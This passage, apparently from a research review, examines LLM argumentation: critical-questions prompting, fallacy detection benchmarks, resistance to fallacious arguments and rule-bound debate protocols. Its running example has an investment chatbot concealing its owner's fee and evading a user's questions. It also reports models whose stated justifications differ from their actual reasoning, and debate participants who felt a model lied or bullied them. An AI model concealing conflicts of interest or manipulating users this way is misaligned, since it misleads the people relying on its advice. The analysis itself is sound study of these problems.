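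| Task | Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6 | 8.55 | 8.95 |
| Reasoning | GPT-4o | 8.3 | 8.2 | 8.45 |
| Reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.45 | 8.25 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.05 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Reasoning | Nemotron 51B | 6.75 | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Maths | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.25 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Maths | GPT-4o | 9.5 | 8.95 | 9.6 |
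| Maths | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.75 | 8.85 | 9.65 |
| Maths | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.95 | 9.35 | 9.55 |
| Maths | Nemotron 51B | 8.75 | 8.55 | 9.15 |

Models scored higher with critical questions in 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in one, with an average gain of about 5%. The margins are small. Each score is an average over 20 problems, so a lead of 0.1 means two extra points in total. GPT-4o also judged its own answers along with the others, and the team sometimes prompted it again when it had marked an answer down for being long.

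Planning alone may account for about half the gain. In a control, Llama and Nemotron drafted a plan and followed it, skipping the critical questions. Over the four comparisons, this raised scores by a total of 0.90 points, compared with 1.90 for the full procedure. The control also removed the retries, so it doesn't show whether the eight questions helped more than a simple "Is this right?" would have with the same number of attempts.

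Castagna and colleagues found that the procedure made a correct answer more likely only when the model sometimes produced one without it. Some faulty plans also passed the critical questions, especially with weaker models.

### Whether reasoning models still need this

None of those five was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out and check a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes reflection and self-correction as a normal part of such models' output. It also cites a finding that checks made after a model reaches a candidate answer rarely change that answer.

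Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured how much prompting models need to correct themselves. Tsui planted the same error (for example, that 1 + 1 is 3) either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

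A blind spot of 100% would mean that the model never recovers from its own error although it can correct the user's. The average was 64.5% for 14 models without reasoning training, while reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. With that word, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.87, slightly above the 0.84 it reached in its reasoning mode. Since one word had such a large effect, the content of Toulmin-style questions may matter less than the prompt to look again.

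These errors were planted, though. When Tsui presented models with their own actual mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%.

Other results are less favourable to self-questioning. *ReFlect* (2026) reports a pilot of 360 runs on long tasks, in which two models of about 70 billion parameters could check their reasoning against a five-point checklist every three steps. The models wrote more, but their answers did not improve. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), showing a model its own answer again adds no new information, so the "revision" is like a fresh attempt.

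Reasoning models therefore probably need Critical-Questions-of-Thought much less in maths and logic, where most of this evidence comes from. Fund B is a different kind of problem because the user lacks facts about the analysts and the fund, and a model that doesn't have those facts can't get them by checking its own reasoning.

### A verdict under cross-examination

Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer to check against. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, instead scored how well models defended whatever verdict they reached. They put nine models through 200 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas in four phases:

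1. The model gives its verdict. The team collects the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it offers the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each text, normally from a list of 13, and rewords Walton's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score the defence from 1 to 3. They judge whether its claims are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion, first for each answer and then for the whole. They also score whether the model kept to its position.

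This produced 6,778 scored defences, counting each judge's scores separately. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and people settled the disagreements. The failure rate was 18.2%, mostly because the reasons given were relevant but too thin. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, failed about half the time and accounted for two thirds of the failures. The other seven failed between 1% and 13% of the time.

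The models contradicted or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases. Judging by the average stability scores, they held firm in roughly 60% and hedged or weakened their position in the other 38%. Henselmans and colleagues interpret this hedging as evasion, but acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish evasion from justified qualification. Narrowing a claim after a good objection is proper in a critical discussion. Defences with weak grounds used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about one and a half times as often as other defences, which is consistent with either interpretation.

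For each of the eight models whose reasoning, or a summary of it, the team could read, the justification followed a different scheme from the reasoning on at least 20% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications. Some of the mismatch may be labelling error, since a single model assigned every scheme and even experts often disagree about them, but random error would not easily explain the shift toward arguments from consequences.

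Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest failure rate, though it also chose the questions and helped judge the answers. Bias in its judging probably doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5.4 rated Claude's defences insufficient about as often as Claude did. Llama's result is less reliable because it often didn't follow the required format, so the judges were scoring text that had been split incorrectly.

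### Counting the questions an argument answers

*TRACE*, the July 2026 proposal for auditing AI agents, scores an argument partly by its coverage, the share of applicable critical questions it answers. The paper's worked example is the argument that schools should fund music programmes to raise maths scores, because pupils who take music lessons score higher. Two argument schemes apply, correlation to cause and practical reasoning. Their critical questions include whether family income could explain both the lessons and the scores, whether stronger maths pupils choose music, and whether tutoring would cost less. The argument contains no answers to these questions, so its coverage is zero. *TRACE* then gives a separate verdict on each claim, accepting the correlation if the data support it, deferring judgement on whether lessons raise scores, and rejecting the funding conclusion as it stands.

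The proposal is untested. The paper specifies a benchmark but reports no results from it, and describes its other main example, a flood rescue, as illustrative. Coverage would also need to be combined with the proposal's other checks on evidence and sources, because a model can fully answer the questions about Fund B's analysts and still leave out the fee.

### Fluent answers and hidden reasons

A model's answer to a critical question can be fluent but have little to do with how the model reached its conclusion. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. A model asked to defend only the first choice could cite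 that principle without any visible fault, because the problem shows up only in the second case.

Another problem with self-questioning is that the same model, with the same gaps, produces both the argument and the check. *TRACE* argues that a model's repeated self-checks come from closely related probability distributions, so their agreement may reflect the model rather than the world. Tsui suggests passing the output to a second model, which would then treat any error as someone else's. This should help with mistakes that a model can recognise but overlooks in its own text, but less with mistakes that both models learned from similar training data.

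Defenders of these methods can reply that a recorded answer gives other people something to check. *GroundWork* (2026) uses Toulmin's parts of an argument as a shared record that people and models can inspect and revise. *TRACE* similarly treats the model's statements as proposals and puts them in labelled fields, where other tests can reject them.

Mayne and colleagues provide some evidence that such records are informative. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases and had five models predict how another model would decide the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

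gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across 18 models, the gain was 11–37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, so any single explanation may mislead. The cases were also two-way choices, such as whether a patient has heart disease, rather than answers to critical questions.

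How far the reply succeeds depends on what the person checking wants to know. A saver needs to know whether the chatbot's answer is true, and can check it against the analysts' record however the chatbot produced it. An auditor who wants to predict what the chatbot will tell other savers needs to know its real reasons, which requires testing more cases, for example by changing the owner's fee and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

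## Recognising a breach of the discussion rules

Suppose the Fund B user asks who the analysts are, and the chatbot replies, "Only nervous amateurs ask that." This reply breaks the freedom rule because it attacks the user for asking. Questions about the analysts' expertise would not reveal that fault. A system that detects such breaches has to determine whether a move breaks one of the ten rules of critical discussion, which one, and why.

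Reciting a rule, applying it and resisting someone who breaks it are different abilities. A model may state the freedom rule word for word but not notice when a reply breaks it. It may also spot a breach in someone else's transcript but give way when a user tries the same tactic on it.

### Three GPT models and the ten rules

In *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o apply the rules. They took 43 fallacious arguments from van Eemeren and Grootendorst, each with the rule it breaks and an explanation, and wrote a close variant of each, for a total of 86. For example, "He just says so because he wants to be elected" became "She only agrees with that because she wants to win their approval." Both arguments cast suspicion on a person's motives, which the dataset labels a breach of the freedom rule.

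They compared three prompts:

- **No rules:** the prompt tells the model that it is the world's leading expert in pragma-dialectics and asks which rule a sentence violates.
- **With rules:** the prompt also lists the ten rules and their definitions.
- **Worked example:** the prompt shows another fallacious argument, explains which rule it breaks, and then asks about the test sentence.

An answer earned credit only if both the rule and the reason were correct.

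| Test items | Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook arguments | No rules | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Textbook arguments | With rules | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Textbook arguments | One worked example | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Part of LOGIC | Two worked examples | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

LOGIC is a collection of 2,449 fallacies, mostly from student quiz websites, sorted under thirteen traditional labels. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz matched six of these labels to four discussion rules. They treated personal attacks and appeals to emotion as breaches of the freedom rule, faulty generalisation and false cause as breaches of the argument scheme rule, circular reasoning as a breach of the starting point rule, and equivocation as a breach of the usage rule. They left out the other seven labels because they couldn't match them reliably to a single rule. The paper mentions both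 300 items and a total of 197 for this subset, but the classes it lists add up to 167.

When the prompt doesn't include the rules, a model has to recall them as well as apply them. Adding the rules to the prompt tripled GPT-4o's score, so part of its difficulty was probably recall. The same change cut GPT-3.5's score by more than half. One reason is that GPT-3.5, like GPT-4, misclassified every breach of the argument scheme rule as a breach of the standpoint or validity rule when given the definitions.

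Every item in both sets breaks a rule, so the experiment tests whether models can identify which rule was broken and why, but not whether they can tell a breach from an acceptable move.

### How much the worked examples gave away

GPT-4o's score of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks because the prompt nearly contained the answer. In one prompt that the paper reproduces, the test sentence is a veiled threat of "consequences for our personal relationship". The worked example above it is also a veiled threat, about the listener's prospects at a company, with an explanation that such pressure breaks the freedom rule. Because the examples came from the same rule class as the test item, a model could copy the rule's name and adapt the explanation. Outside an experiment, nobody could pick such an example without already knowing which rule the move breaks.

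The close variants may have made this easier. The scores for individual rules are in sevenths, quarters and thirds, which fits 43 scored items better than 86, so one item in each pair may have served as example material for the other. If only 43 items counted, GPT-4's drop from 0.49 to 0.42 is a difference of three answers and could easily be chance.

Copying can't fully explain these results, though. The LOGIC prompts contained two examples of the correct rule, and the models still got fewer than a third of the items right. They seem to have needed examples that closely resembled the test item. The examples of personal attacks used words like "moron" and "Nazi", while a typical LOGIC attack says that students who want phones in school don't know what they are talking about. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had correctly explained every textbook breach of the freedom rule after a worked example, but they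 got only 2% of LOGIC's personal attacks right.

The answer key may also be at fault. One LOGIC item is the claim that people who love their family will buy a new security system. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz count it as a breach of the freedom rule, but elsewhere they say that asking listeners whether they want their children to be safe breaks the relevance rule, because it exploits feelings instead of giving an argument. The two appeals are almost the same, yet a model that answered "relevance rule" for the security system got no credit. No model scored above 8% on appeals to emotion.

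*Evaluation of an LLM in Identifying Logical Fallacies* (Lim and Perrault, 2024) tested GPT-4 on traditional fallacy labels and found that its answers matched the labels in a dataset 79% of the time. The rule experiment used different labels, items and scoring, so the gap between 79% and 29% doesn't measure the difficulty of pragma-dialectics alone.

Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz tested three models that are now old. A list of definitions failed to help two of them, while closely matched examples helped all three. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that argumentation theory does not improve the models' performance.

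### A fallacy as a scheme whose questions fail

In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) tested detectors against Walton's idea of a fallacy instead, so whether an argument is a fallacy depends on the answers to the critical questions for its argument scheme. For a personal attack, the questions are whether evidence supports the allegation, whether character is relevant in this type of dialogue, and whether the attacker wants the claim rejected or only given less weight. A personal attack is not a fallacy if all three questions have good answers.

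They wrote a sound and a fallacious argument for each of seven schemes and gave all fourteen to GPT-4 and to RoBERTa, which they had trained on excerpts from presidential debates and Reddit. The table shows half of the arguments. For the last column, GPT-4 had to choose between four types of fallacy and "none".

| Argument | Intended verdict | RoBERTa, yes or no | GPT-4, yes or no | GPT-4, naming a type |
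|---|---|---|---|---|
| A virology professor says sneezing can spread viruses, so it can | Sound | Flagged | Passed | Passed |
| Stephen Hawking said AI could end the human race, so it could | Fallacy | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Most people wear black at funerals, so it is acceptable | Sound | Flagged | Passed | Flagged |
| Most people drive 10 mph over the limit, so it is acceptable | Fallacy | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
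| Most climate scientists say humans cause warming, so there is reason to believe it | Sound | Flagged | Passed | Flagged |
| Steve has cheated in exams, so doubt his claim that someone copied from him | Sound | Passed | Flagged | Flagged |
| The CEO had a drink-driving conviction in college, so doubt the sales report | Fallacy | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

GPT-4's yes-or-no answers were right for twelve of the fourteen arguments and RoBERTa's for eight. RoBERTa had been far ahead on test data from the same sources as the training data, with a macro F1 of 79.6 out of 100 against GPT-4's 51.1. RoBERTa had apparently learned what fallacies look like in those sources. Fourteen arguments are too few for a ranking, but the pairs show that a detector can catch every bad appeal to popularity by flagging all such appeals, good or bad, and an ordinary score hides this.

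The two theories also classify appeals to popularity differently. For Walton, "most people do this" and "most people believe this" are schemes, and the funeral argument is a sound use of one. In pragma-dialectics, the classification depends on how the speaker appeals to the crowd. "Everybody says so, so it must be true" breaks rule 8 because it uses an unsuitable scheme. Playing on an audience's feelings or prejudices breaks the relevance rule because it gives no argument. LOGIC has one label for both, *ad populum*, which is why Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz left it out.

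The difference affects what a detector can find. A detector that works through critical questions needs a scheme to start from, and the remark about children's safety cites no majority view for it to question. A detector that uses the discussion rules can still flag the remark because the speaker has offered no argument. For "Most of our clients already hold it", the two theories lead to much the same test: whether other clients' choices are a good reason for this user to buy.

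### Naming a fallacy and detecting one

Most recent work uses traditional fallacy labels. In *Beyond Logical Forms*, Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino tested six models on the LOGIC dataset. With only the names of the thirteen fallacy types in the prompt, the models labelled 56–63% of the arguments correctly. The team then had one model explain why each training example was fallacious and another extract a few typical patterns for each type. One pattern for a red herring is a shift from the original issue to an irrelevant topic. With these patterns, similar examples and explanations in the prompt, o4-mini reached 74.2%. Adding only definitions had barely changed its score, which fits the result with the ten rules that models gain more from seeing what a fallacy typically looks like than from reading its definition.

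Some of the remaining errors are debatable. For example, a doctor who defends a drug as standard practice in the department could be appealing to popularity or to irrelevant authority. When o4-mini listed five possible patterns for each argument, its first choice belonged to the correct type 66.7% of the time, and at least one of the five did 88.5% of the time.

Papadopulos and colleagues say that reasoning models were consistently superior, but in their own table GPT-4o scored 73.2% with patterns in the prompt, higher than the two reasoning models, o4-mini (72.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (70.5%). They also cite *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on Reddit posts with twisted logic, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?", and on generated sentences of the same kind. Reasoning models were generally better at naming the type of fallacy, but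 often worse at judging whether a sentence was fallacious at all, because they overanalysed sound sentences and flagged them.

One possible reason is that these models hold everyday arguments to the standards of formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that they prioritise formal rules over everyday acceptability, and that instructing them otherwise has limited effect. A detector that required formal validity would reject most arguments that follow Walton's schemes, including appeals to a good doctor's advice as well as a quack's.

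Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* contest scored systems separately on detecting fallacies and naming their type. Systems also had to identify the schemes of sound arguments. The organisers chose sound arguments that resemble fallacies, which makes detection harder than in most benchmarks. In the official results (Touché, 2026), the best detector had a macro F1 of 0.807, catching 78% of the fallacies and wrongly flagging 17% of the sound arguments. The best system for naming fallacies reached 0.859.

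The top detector score of 0.957 on an "enhanced" version of the texts is misleading. The organisers apparently could see the correct labels when they wrote this version, and its wording seems to reveal them, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.884.

Breaches can also be hard to recognise without context, especially for rules about conduct, because a breach can depend on what the other party has just said. *ForEx* (2026), which tested 15 models on fallacies about climate change, suggests that single sentences may leave out information needed to detect a fallacy. *Touché26-Fallacy-Detection* (2026) describes how the contest's organisers dealt with this by rewriting each Reddit comment to include relevant context from the thread title and the comment it answered. Most of the textbook arguments in the rule experiment were single sentences with nothing before them.

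### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

Users of a fallacy detector need to know how often it flags good arguments. Benchmarks often report low rates, but *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* shows why these are unreliable. Singh, Pathak and Singh had annotators examine 183 supposedly non-fallacious items from four benchmarks. Only three were sound arguments that used the same scheme as a fallacy. Most of the others were different kinds of argument or not arguments at all, so a detector could avoid flagging them just because they looked different from fallacies.

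The team then created the missing test items by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sound argument for each fallacious comment, on the same topic and with the same scheme. Another model filtered the results, and human annotators judged 67 of a sample of 72 to be valid. The table shows how often each detector flagged sound material when it had to name a type of fallacy or answer "none".

| Detector | Benchmark's own non-fallacious comments | Sound arguments that share a fallacy's scheme |
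|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained on the benchmark | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

As a control, Gemini also wrote arguments on the same topics that used a different scheme. ModernBERT gave 85.9% of these the fallacy label for the scheme they used, and 0.4% the label of the original fallacy. This shows that ModernBERT had learned to recognise a scheme but not to judge whether an argument used it properly.

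The percentages depend on how Gemini wrote the arguments, so they don't predict error rates in ordinary use. But ModernBERT also flagged seven of thirteen sound arguments written by people. One of these cited the scientific consensus on climate change, and the model labelled it an appeal to the majority.

The prompt's wording strongly affects which arguments a model flags. When the three language models only had to say whether an argument was fallacious, they flagged sound arguments that shared a fallacy's scheme less often than they flagged the benchmark's ordinary comments. Similarly, in 2023 GPT-4 flagged two of the seven sound arguments when given a yes-or-no prompt, but five when it had to choose a type. A developer should therefore probably ask whether an argument is fallacious before asking for the type, and check that this doesn't make the detector miss more real fallacies.

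The appeal to the virology professor is sound because the professor is an expert on viruses. A detector can't classify such an appeal from its form, and may need to look the expert up. The same applies to Fund B, since a message citing a named analyst with a strong record in such funds could have the same structure as the original.

Relevant personal attacks are harder still. GPT-4 flagged the doubts about Steve with both prompts, although a record of cheating clearly bears on whether to believe his account of who copied from whom. It also flagged an argument about a car salesman who recommends petrol cars as more reliable but drives an electric one. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence class that argument as sound, although it concludes that the salesman's argument "is not valid". By their own third question, this conclusion goes too far, since petrol cars may be more reliable whatever the salesman drives,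 so GPT-4's answer is defensible.

Suppose the Fund B user finds out about the fee and says, "You only recommend it because your owner earns a fee." This has the same form as "He just says so because he wants to be elected." A detector that had learned from the textbook label would flag the user's best objection and so help the seller. Walton's questions handle the case better, because the user has evidence of the fee, the fee bears on the chatbot's reliability, and the user only needs to conclude that the recommendation deserves less weight. Pragma-dialectics could also allow the remark if the user is challenging the recommendation and not trying to silence the chatbot, but a single sentence doesn't show which the user is doing.

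### Resisting a fallacious argument

Tests of resistance to fallacies make the model a participant in the discussion. In LOGICOM, a test from *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 tried to persuade another model of 200 debatable claims, such as that declawing cats should be illegal. Each debate lasted up to ten rounds. In one version the persuader used ordinary reasoning, and in another a helper model rewrote its turns to include fallacies.

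GPT-3.5 accepted 29% of the claims after ordinary reasoning and 37% after fallacies, while GPT-4 accepted 37% and 67%. The paper's headline result is that fallacies convinced the two models 41% and 69% more often, but these averages imply increases of about 28% and 81%. Having a helper doesn't explain the effect on GPT-4. In a third version, the helper improved the persuader's logical arguments. GPT-4 was persuaded of almost no claims with this helper that it rejected with the fallacious one, but the reverse happened on 28% of claims.

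Since the claims were matters of opinion, LOGICOM can't show that a model was wrong to change its mind. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, therefore used 1,952 factual questions, with about ten fallacious arguments for each. Their test, LoFa, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question. The test continues only if the answer is correct.
2. The model sees a false claim with no argument for it. The test continues only if the model does not accept the claim.
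3. The model sees up to three fallacious arguments for the claim and answers the question again after each one.

The score after *k* arguments is the share of the remaining cases in which the model has not switched to a wrong answer:

LFR@*k* = (cases still correct or unsure after *k* arguments) / (cases that passed steps 1 and 2)

Larger models resisted better. After three arguments, the smallest version of Llama 3.1 scored 59.8% on average and the largest scored 77.2%. On one of the four question sets, GPT-4 scored 70.9% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.4%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

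GPT-4 was especially weak against appeals to authority, scoring 39.2% on that set. Yet it had correctly flagged both bad appeals to authority among the fourteen arguments from 2023. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but these results would be expected if spotting a fallacy and resisting it are separate abilities.

It is less clear that the fallacies themselves misled the models. Shen and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 invent plausible false facts for the arguments, so a model may have been misled by false evidence, such as an invented expert finding, and not by the faulty reasoning. Testing models on well-formed arguments that use the same false facts would help to separate the two causes.

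LoFa also rewards stubbornness. Every scored case starts with a correct answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would score 100%. In a real discussion, that model would break the concluding rule whenever the other party was right.

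## Debaters and moderators bound by discussion rules

One way to keep a model from being gullible or stubborn is to give it rules for the discussion itself, such as answering challenges and giving up claims it can't defend. Researchers have tried this, more or less strictly, with models in three roles:

- A **debater** defends a standpoint and may make only permitted moves.
- A **partner** questions the user's reasons without taking a side.
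- A **moderator** defends no standpoint and holds other people to the rules.

In the Fund B case, the investment chatbot would be the debater and would have to respond when the user asks who the analysts are. The partner would be a second program that asks the user why they want to move their savings. The moderator would follow a conversation between the user and a human seller, and step in when the seller dodges a question.

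### A formal dialogue model

The ten rules of critical discussion leave a lot to judgement. A formal dialogue model is stricter. It lists the moves each party may make, specifies which replies each move allows, and keeps a record of what each party is committed to. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes this record, called a commitment store, as public, so either party can hold the other to it. The idea comes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. In its simplest form, if *C* is a speaker's store, asserting *P* adds it and withdrawing *P* removes it:

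*C* → *C* ∪ {*P*} after an assertion, and *C* → *C* \ {*P*} after a withdrawal

Yuan, Moore and Grierson published the DE model in 2008 for educational debates between a person and a computer. It has five kinds of move:

- **Assertion:** "P."
- **Question:** "Is it the case that P?" The only permitted answers are "P", "not P" and "no commitment to P".
- **Challenge:** "Why P?"
- **Withdrawal:** "No commitment to P."
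- **Resolution demand:** "Resolve whether P." This makes a party whose commitments conflict choose between them.

The table plays out an invented discussion of Fund B with these moves. The last column tracks only the chatbot's commitments.

| Step | Move | Type | Chatbot's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chatbot states that the user should buy Fund B | Assertion | Buy Fund B |
| 2 | The user asks why | Challenge | No change |
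| 3 | The chatbot states that leading analysts recommend it | Assertion | Adds: analysts recommend it |
| 4 | The user asks whether the owner gains if the user buys | Question | No change |
| 5 | The chatbot answers that the owner does not | Assertion | Adds: the owner gains nothing |
| 6 | The user asks whether the owner earns a fee on each sale | Question | No change |
| 7 | The chatbot answers that the owner does | Assertion | Adds: the owner earns a fee |
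| 8 | The user demands a decision on whether the owner gains | Resolution demand | No change |
| 9 | The chatbot gives up its claim that the owner gains nothing | Withdrawal | Removes: the owner gains nothing |

The record helps the user here, because the chatbot can't quietly drop what it said at step 5. But the user learns about the fee only because they thought to ask. At step 7 the chatbot could also have answered "no commitment", which the rules permit, and the user would have learned nothing. After step 9, the chatbot is still committed to the advice to buy.

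### Fifty-one debates

De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, tested how language models debate under the DE rules. They collected 51 debates. In 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo with the rules in its prompt. In 10, a person debated ordinary ChatGPT, which the researchers believed ran on the same model at the time. In the other 13, two rule-bound models debated each other.

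The participants were not professional debaters, and they knew that their opponent was an AI. They chose their own topics, preferably ones they had strong opinions about. These ranged from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the UK should legalise cannabis. The rule-bound model first had to work out the participant's position and then argue for the opposite. Before each reply, it wrote brief notes on both sides' positions and strategies.

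The original DE rules didn't work well with a language model. In early tests, the debater sometimes questioned every statement the user made, and the rules didn't cover concessions well enough. De Wynter and Yuan limited the number of questions and told the model to write "I concede" when it ran out of arguments or could not refute the user.

The table gives the results for debates between a person and a model. Where a cell has two figures, they come from different parts of the paper.

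| Measure | ChatGPT | GPT-4 Turbo with DE rules |
|---|---|---|
| Debates | 10 | 28 |
| Participants' satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rating of the AI's persuasive skill, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Participants who said they changed their position | 3% | 11% |
| Debates in which the person conceded | 1 | 10 |
| Participants who thought they had won | 50% | 40% or 32% |
| Debates the person won, according to annotators | 30% or 50% | 44% or 29% |

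The 3% must be wrong or must have some other basis, since one person in ten would be 10%. The 11% fits three people out of 28. Suppose nobody changed their position after debating ChatGPT. If the two systems were equally persuasive, all three people would still fall in the larger group by chance 39% of the time:

(28 × 27 × 26) / (38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.39

The paper also reports the annotators' verdicts inconsistently. In one pair of figures, people did better against the rule-bound model than against ChatGPT, but in the other pair they did much worse. It says in one place that the ChatGPT debates were two turns longer on average, and in another that they were shorter.

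Concessions differed more, with 10 of 28 people conceding to the rule-bound model. Only about three of the 28 said they had changed their position, so most of those who conceded apparently kept their view. Conceding ends the game under the DE rules, so a person may concede because they can't think of another reply or have lost patience.

Participants' comments on the model were mixed. One was pleased that it "is making me think: did I consider that?" Another praised its follow-up questions for making them examine why they felt as they did. A third noticed that the debate became less polarised as it went on. But three said the model was lying, and several felt that it was trying to make them doubt themselves or, as one put it, to "bully" them. The prompt had told the model to be honest and to avoid personal remarks.

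The experiment can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the rest of the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions told it to change the user's mind and to plan a strategy at every turn. ChatGPT's opening prompt only called it a debating bot helping the user get better at debate. A goal and a plan might make a model more persuasive even without rules.

It is also unclear how strictly the model followed the rules, because they were instructions in a prompt and no separate program blocked a forbidden move. De Wynter and Yuan wrote prompts for checking whether each reply matched its declared strategy, but they don't report how often it did. In Mastrothanasis, Kladaki and Alexopoulos (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Rhetorical Art*, an early version of ChatGPT sometimes broke much simpler rules, adapted from school rhetoric clubs, and it drifted off topic in long debates.

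### What listeners did when they knew about the AI

Written debates might favour a model that produces fluent text instantly while its opponent has to type. De Wynter and Yuan therefore turned the transcripts into audio, with two similar male voices, and played them to three groups of five listeners. Group A did not know that any speaker was an AI, Group B knew that at least one was, and Group C knew which speakers were AIs.

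Listeners in Group A reported changing their position in 62% of cases, compared with 34% in Group B and 35% in Group C. The two informed groups also made more critical comments. Some listeners called the AI's arguments repetitive or said it sounded as if it were quoting a politician. Both groups generally said that knowing about the AI had not affected their choice of winner.

This is a large difference, but it comes from only fifteen people. The percentages are consistent with 255 answers per group, the number five listeners would give if each heard all 51 debates. Answers from the same listener are not independent, and one easily swayed person could raise a group's figure by up to 20 points. The difference may also reflect the kinds of people in each group. The 62% counts all reported changes of position, not only those towards the AI's side.

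If the effect is real, disclosure made listeners less likely to change their minds overall. Nobody checked whether they became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. A listener who discounts everything an AI argues would also discount a sound argument, so disclosure alone doesn't meet the standard for a safeguard.

### Models as judges of a debate

De Wynter and Yuan also tested whether models that can hold a debate can assess one. Five professional annotators extracted the arguments from each transcript and scored them on criteria such as whether the reasons were relevant and whether the speaker had answered counterarguments. They then chose a winner. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 did the same.

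The annotators agreed closely about the arguments, with an average weighted kappa of 0.86. No model's average agreement with them exceeded about 0.3. The models often gave most arguments the same score, and sometimes found no argument in a passage where people had found one. They were also less consistent than the annotators, who chose the player they had given more points as the winner 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 35% of the time.

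The annotators also disagreed with each other about who won. Their kappa was only 0.41, and GPT-4o's agreement with their verdicts was similar, at 0.49. However, the models were biased toward the second player, which was always an AI. On average, they named it the winner 62% of the time, compared with 37% for people, and they almost never declared a draw.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models don't understand the debates, and that an agent can argue successfully without understanding. The evidence doesn't fully support the first conclusion, because low agreement on a detailed scoring scheme could also come from the prompt or the output format, and two of the models often didn't follow the format. The tests do show that these models, which are now old, would have been poor judges of the quality of individual arguments.

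### Winning by the rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a stricter system called PERSUASIO. It uses a protocol that Henry Prakken published in 2006. A program classifies every sentence as a type of move, updates the commitments and ends the debate when someone gives up their original claim or accepts the opponent's. These are the typical replies:

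| After this move | The other party may |
|---|---|
| Claim P | Ask why, claim the opposite, concede P or question P |
| Ask why P | Give reasons for P or retract P |
| Give reasons for P | Ask why, concede or question any of the reasons |
| Question P | Claim P, claim the opposite or retract P |
| Concede or retract P | No reply is needed |

The third row contains no direct reply that attacks the step from the reasons to the claim, though many critical questions attack that step. For example, a Fund B user may accept that analysts recommend the fund and still ask whether the recommendation applies to someone with small savings.

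Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The researchers produced a formal ranking of all 22 debaters from wins and losses under the protocol, and a perceived ranking from 9,702 judgements by online workers, who read two short excerpts at a time and chose the more persuasive speaker.

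All nine systems ranked above every person in perceived persuasiveness. In the formal ranking, a student came first, and the two systems that readers found most persuasive came 13th and 14th. Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between sounding persuasive and arguing well.

The rankings differ, but the formal one doesn't show that the students argued better overall. The systems' average place in it was 8th and the students' was about 14th, with students in the last eight places. A model could also rank higher by refusing to concede, because each model decided for itself whether it had lost. One that argued soundly but often conceded would rank low. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing the results with an independent judge's.

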